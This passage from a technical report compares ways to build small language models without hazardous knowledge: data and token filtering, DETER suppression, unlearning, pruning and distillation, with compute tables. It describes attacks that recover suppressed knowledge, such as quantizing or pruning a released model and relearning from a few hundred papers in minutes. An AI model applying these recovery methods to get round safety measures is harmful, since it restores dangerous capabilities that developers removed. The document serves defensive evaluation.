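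If the developer applies unlearning after pruning and retraining, those steps cannot undo it. The released model's hazardous knowledge is then suppressed rather than removed, with the weaknesses shown in the RMU row of the SGTM table, and a user who quantizes the model may weaken the suppression further. Unlearning last is reasonable as a final step for a student that already has little hazardous knowledge, but it is a poor substitute for removing that knowledge from the student.

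The best-supported method is to unlearn the hazardous knowledge in a copy of the parent, then use that copy only as a teacher, training a student model on its outputs. The student starts from weights that never held the knowledge, or that the developer has damaged heavily enough to need rebuilding. The evidence comes from unpruned models of at most 300 million parameters, plus one test on an undertrained model of two billion.

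Whatever the order, evaluators should measure the WMDP and relearning scores on the model in the form that people will run, because a full-precision score can miss a rebound in hazardous knowledge. An attacker can quantize or lightly prune a released model in minutes without any hazardous text, so evaluators should include both methods in the attack settings when they search for the fastest way to recover the knowledge. The filtered control has to go through the same compression, since rounding and pruning can shift its score too.

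## Choosing between a filtered parent, a random start and a cleaned parent

A developer who wants a small model without hazardous knowledge can prune it from a parent trained on filtered data, train it from a random start on filtered data, or suppress the knowledge in an unfiltered parent and build the small model from that parent. The best choice depends mostly on which parent the developer already has and how many small models they want to make.

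### The cost in parameters and tokens

Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. One unit here is a billion parameters trained on a billion tokens. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues reported for their 6.9-billion-parameter models, a unit takes about four GPU-hours.

Xu and colleagues used realistic sizes in their experiments, with an 8B parent trained on 200 billion tokens and 4.5B students retrained on 50 billion. Training a 4.5B model from a random start on 250 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 250 = 1,125 units of compute, or about 4,500 GPU-hours. Pruning an existing parent to the same size and retraining it on 50 billion tokens takes 225 units, a fifth as much, and the two models end up with similar accuracy.

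Distillation adds the teacher's forward passes, in which the teacher makes its predictions but doesn't learn from them. Glarou and Jaggi count a forward pass as a third of a full training step for a model of the same size. The cost of each student is then

$$C = n_S\,t + \frac{n_T\,t}{3} + \frac{n_P\,t_P}{k}$$

Here n_S, n_T and n_P are the parameter counts of the student, teacher and parent, t and t_P are the numbers of tokens used to train the student and the parent, and k is the number of students that share the parent's training compute. If the parent already exists, the last term is zero. In the table, every teacher has 8 billion parameters.

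| Route | Calculation | Units per student |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, 250B tokens | 4.5 × 250 | 1,125 |
| Random start, 250B tokens, with a teacher | 1,125 + 8 × 250 / 3 | 1,792 |
| Pruned from an existing parent, 50B tokens | 4.5 × 50 | 225 |
| Pruned from an existing parent, with a teacher | 225 + 8 × 50 / 3 | 358 |
| New filtered parent, one student | 8 × 200 + 358 | 1,958 |
| New filtered parent, three students | 1,600 / 3 + 358 | 892 |
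| New filtered parent, ten students | 1,600 / 10 + 358 | 518 |

Training a new filtered parent takes fewer units per student than separate random starts when there are three or more students. With two students, it takes 1,158 units per student, about the same as the 1,125 for a random start.

These figures are rough. Xu and colleagues trained both routes on the same number of tokens, but the parent was larger, so their pruning pipeline used 1,825 units of compute without a teacher. With that compute, the random start could have trained on about 405 billion tokens. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out the parent's compute can overstate the benefit of pruning. The formula also doesn't suit sparse pruning. On their hardware, a model with half its weights set to zero trained no faster than the full 8B model, so retraining it would take 400 units instead of 225.

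Running the teacher may take less compute than the formula suggests. By the formula, running Meta's 8B and 70B teachers should have taken several times as much compute as training Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Meta reported about a tenth as much compute as that training, presumably because it ran the teachers on only part of the text.

The parent in the example is also small by commercial standards. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 120,000 units of compute, and nobody would repeat that just to make a few 4.5B students.

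### When the developer can train the parent again

If a company would train the large parent model anyway, filtering its training data adds only the compute needed to run the filter. The Deep Ignorance pipeline added less than 1% to the training compute, which would be under 16 units for the parent in the example.

Casper and colleagues read the existing studies as showing that filtering out an entire scientific or engineering domain protects durably, while filtering for toxicity or narrower scientific topics does not. They leave open whether filtering works where harmful and useful skills are closely linked, as in hacking and cyber defence. They also warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run and have to start again. In the example, that mistake wastes 1,600 units. A pilot model of half a billion parameters would use about five, though a filter that works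 on the pilot might still miss text that a larger model could learn from.

Document filters have to keep or discard a whole page, and a page about something else may contain a few useful sentences on the hazardous subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, used medicine as the stand-in subject and an educational web corpus as the training text. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in the documents that a classifier flagged as medical, only half the tokens were medical. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to label single tokens. One version of their method keeps the tokens labelled medical in the input but excludes them from the training loss, and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

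The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest placeholder model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one 30th of the compute. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

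The 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure an attacker's work. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8B models on medical papers, the token-filtered placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Token filtering was therefore about nine times as resistant as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison at 1.03 billion parameters and found token filtering only 2.2 times as resistant. Their document filter was set to catch 99% of medical documents, even though more than half of what it removed wasn't medical, which probably left less room for token filtering to do better.

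Token filtering also takes little compute. The classifier runs every token through two networks of 224 million parameters each, which by the measure above adds about 2% to the compute for an 8B parent.

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that raises the model's loss on the most medical of the removed documents. This adds about 2% to the compute and, by their estimate, increases memory use by a third to a half. The extra memory holds a separate set of running averages for the suppression steps. When the two kinds of step shared one set, the suppression looked much stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

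At 1.03 billion parameters, the DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. A model protected by document filtering alone needed 0.10 million, so the attack took about 20 times as many tokens against DETER. This ratio rose with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters, although the largest model used a weaker suppression setting than the others.

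Both budgets are tiny in absolute terms. At the attack's batch size, 0.10 million tokens is about three training steps and 2.09 million is about 51. At 8,000 tokens per paper, the attacker needs around 260 papers instead of a dozen, and the fine-tuning takes minutes either way. On medical exam questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks, which used up to 16 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they don't claim that the trend extends to hazardous subjects or larger models.

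Another option at this stage is SGTM, which confines knowledge of a subject to weights that the developer later deletes. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the SGTM model resisted the attack better than the strictly filtered model for the first 150 steps, but both needed 350 steps to reach the target.

No published study appears to have tested whether a student pruned from a filtered parent keeps the parent's resistance to relearning. There is a theoretical reason to expect that it doesn't gain any hazardous knowledge along the way. Rosati and colleagues prove that a model trained with complete filtering holds no information about the withheld documents D_H. If the calibration text, the retraining text and the teacher are equally clean, the argument extends to a student with weights θ_S made from a parent with weights θ_P:

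$$I(D_H;\theta_S) \le I(D_H;\theta_P) = 0$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the withheld text. Pruning and retraining can't create information about documents that neither the parent nor the student saw. But real filters miss some documents, and a large parent may learn more from those than a small model would and pass that knowledge on to the student. The inequality also doesn't limit how quickly the student could learn the subject from an attacker's data, and the general head start from pruned weights could make that learning faster.

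DETER's additional protection may be less likely to survive pruning because DETER changes the parent's weights to suppress the subject, and some evidence suggests that pruning and quantization can reverse such changes. DETER also trains on the hazardous documents, though only as negative examples, so the information argument no longer applies. A developer who intends to prune the parent should filter it first, then check whether suppression adds any protection in the finished student.

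### When the only parent is unfiltered

A developer who has only an open-weight parent such as Llama 3.1 8B can instead train the student from a random start on filtered text. This is the best-supported route for a single student, because every filtered model in the Deep Ignorance study began this way. It takes 1,125 units in the example. It fails if the filter misses too much, or if the developer adds an unfiltered teacher to improve the student. The student will also lack whatever the parent learned from its trillions of extra tokens.

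The developer can instead suppress the knowledge in a copy of the parent and use that copy to teach a model that starts from random weights, which raises the compute to 1,792 units. The evidence for this route comes from Lee and colleagues' small models. The main reason to spend the extra 667 units is that a strong teacher may make a more capable student, though it may still pass on traces of the knowledge. Partly resetting the parent's weights, as UNDO does, might save some compute, but at two billion parameters that method did no better than competing methods.

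Pruning the unfiltered parent and filtering only the retraining text takes 225 to 358 units and has the weakest support. Rathi and Radford tested a related case in models of up to 521 million parameters and found that starting the filtering 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A student pruned from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained on 94 billion tokens gets filtered text for only the last 0.6% of its training, counting the parent's. Pruning also removes some of what the parent learned, which didn't happen in their experiment, but nobody has shown that it removes enough.

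Proving that the pruned student is clean can take more compute than pruning saves. The relearning test needs a control trained from scratch on filtered data, which takes 1,125 units. A developer who trains that control already has a clean model of the size they wanted and could release it. Producing both the pruned student and the control takes 1,483 units, about a third more than the control alone.

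Pruning still makes sense if one control can serve several students. A random start trained on the same 50 billion tokens with a clean teacher could also serve as the control and would take fewer units (358). It would be generally weaker and would probably relearn more slowly, which would bias the comparison against the pruned student. If the student relearned as slowly as this control, the result would be convincing. If it relearned faster, the developer couldn't tell whether the cause was hazardous knowledge or general ability.

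Using a different parent may be simpler. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered 6.9B models, and pruning one of them to 4.5B and retraining it on 50 billion tokens, with the unpruned model as teacher, would take about 340 units. This parent is much weaker than Llama 3.1 8B, but that may be acceptable to a developer whose main requirement is a model without hazardous biology knowledge.

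### The case for an unfiltered parent and a filtered student

Some developers will want a parent that knows the hazardous subject. Vaccine researchers and biosecurity teams have legitimate uses for such a model, and a company can offer it to vetted users through its own servers, where it can monitor requests and withdraw access. These developers can argue that only the small model has to be free of hazardous knowledge, because only the small model leaves the company's servers. Filtering the parent's training data also removes harmless text. To remove 99% of the medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi had to cut a fifth of their corpus.

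Rathi and Radford found that token filtering can make it easier to train a model to refuse, which counts against another argument for an unfiltered model, that it has to understand a dangerous request to refuse it. After they trained their 1.8B models to refuse medical questions, the placeholder model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also worse at telling one medical specialty from another, so a developer who wants to allow some virology and refuse the rest would have a harder time with a filtered model.

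Keeping the parent unfiltered makes the student harder to clean. The developer has to secure the parent's weights, because cleaning the student would be pointless if they leaked. They also have to filter the calibration text, the retraining text and anything the parent writes for the student to learn from. If the student starts from the parent's weights or learns from its probabilities, they need to run a relearning test against a control. A random start with a clean teacher avoids inheritance, but then the student gains nothing from the unfiltered parent.

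Rathi and Radford suggest reversing the order, so that the developer first trains a filtered model for the public, then trains the dual-use material back into a copy for trusted users. They argue that this is fairly efficient for the developer, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, but that an attacker would still need a lot of compute. A company that makes small models could also use the filtered model as the parent of every student, but it would have to prune from it before adding the hazardous material back. Nobody has tested this arrangement with pruned students, and the copy for trusted users might be worse at biology than a model trained on the full data from the beginning.

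### When an outsider has to judge the claim

An outside reviewer usually has the student's weights, a model card and a claim such as "we filtered the training data". That claim may be true of the retraining text without covering the parent's training data. A mathematical result can mislead in the same way. In the setting Rosati and colleagues analyse, training may begin from the fixed weights of an existing model, and the withheld documents are a fresh sample independent of those weights. Complete filtering then leaves zero information about that sample, even if the existing model learned the same subject from other documents. A developer could therefore accurately report zero information for a student cut from an unfiltered parent. The reviewer should also ask for the parent's filtering record, including how much text the filter removed.

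If the developer claims a random start, the reviewer can compare the student's weights with those of likely parents. A match is strong evidence against the claim. Failing to find a match is weaker evidence for the claim if the student is much smaller than the suspected parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* reports that its test becomes substantially less accurate as the pruning ratio rises, because pruning removes the features it relies on. The reviewer also needs a written statement of which teacher the developer used and what data it trained on, since the weights don't show this.

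Most reviewers have enough compute for the attack but not for the control. Fine-tuning a 4.5B student on 305 million tokens takes about 1.4 units, and trying ten learning rates takes 14. The control matters because even a filtered model can relearn quickly, as Glarou and Jaggi's did. Without it, a reviewer who saw a student recover that fast might wrongly conclude that the student had inherited the knowledge. The student would still be easy to misuse, which may be all the reviewer needs to know for a release decision.

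To judge whether the knowledge came from the parent, the reviewer should ask the developer for the control along with the student. If the developer has no control and the parent has no record of filtering, it is reasonable to assume that the student retains some of the parent's hazardous knowledge.
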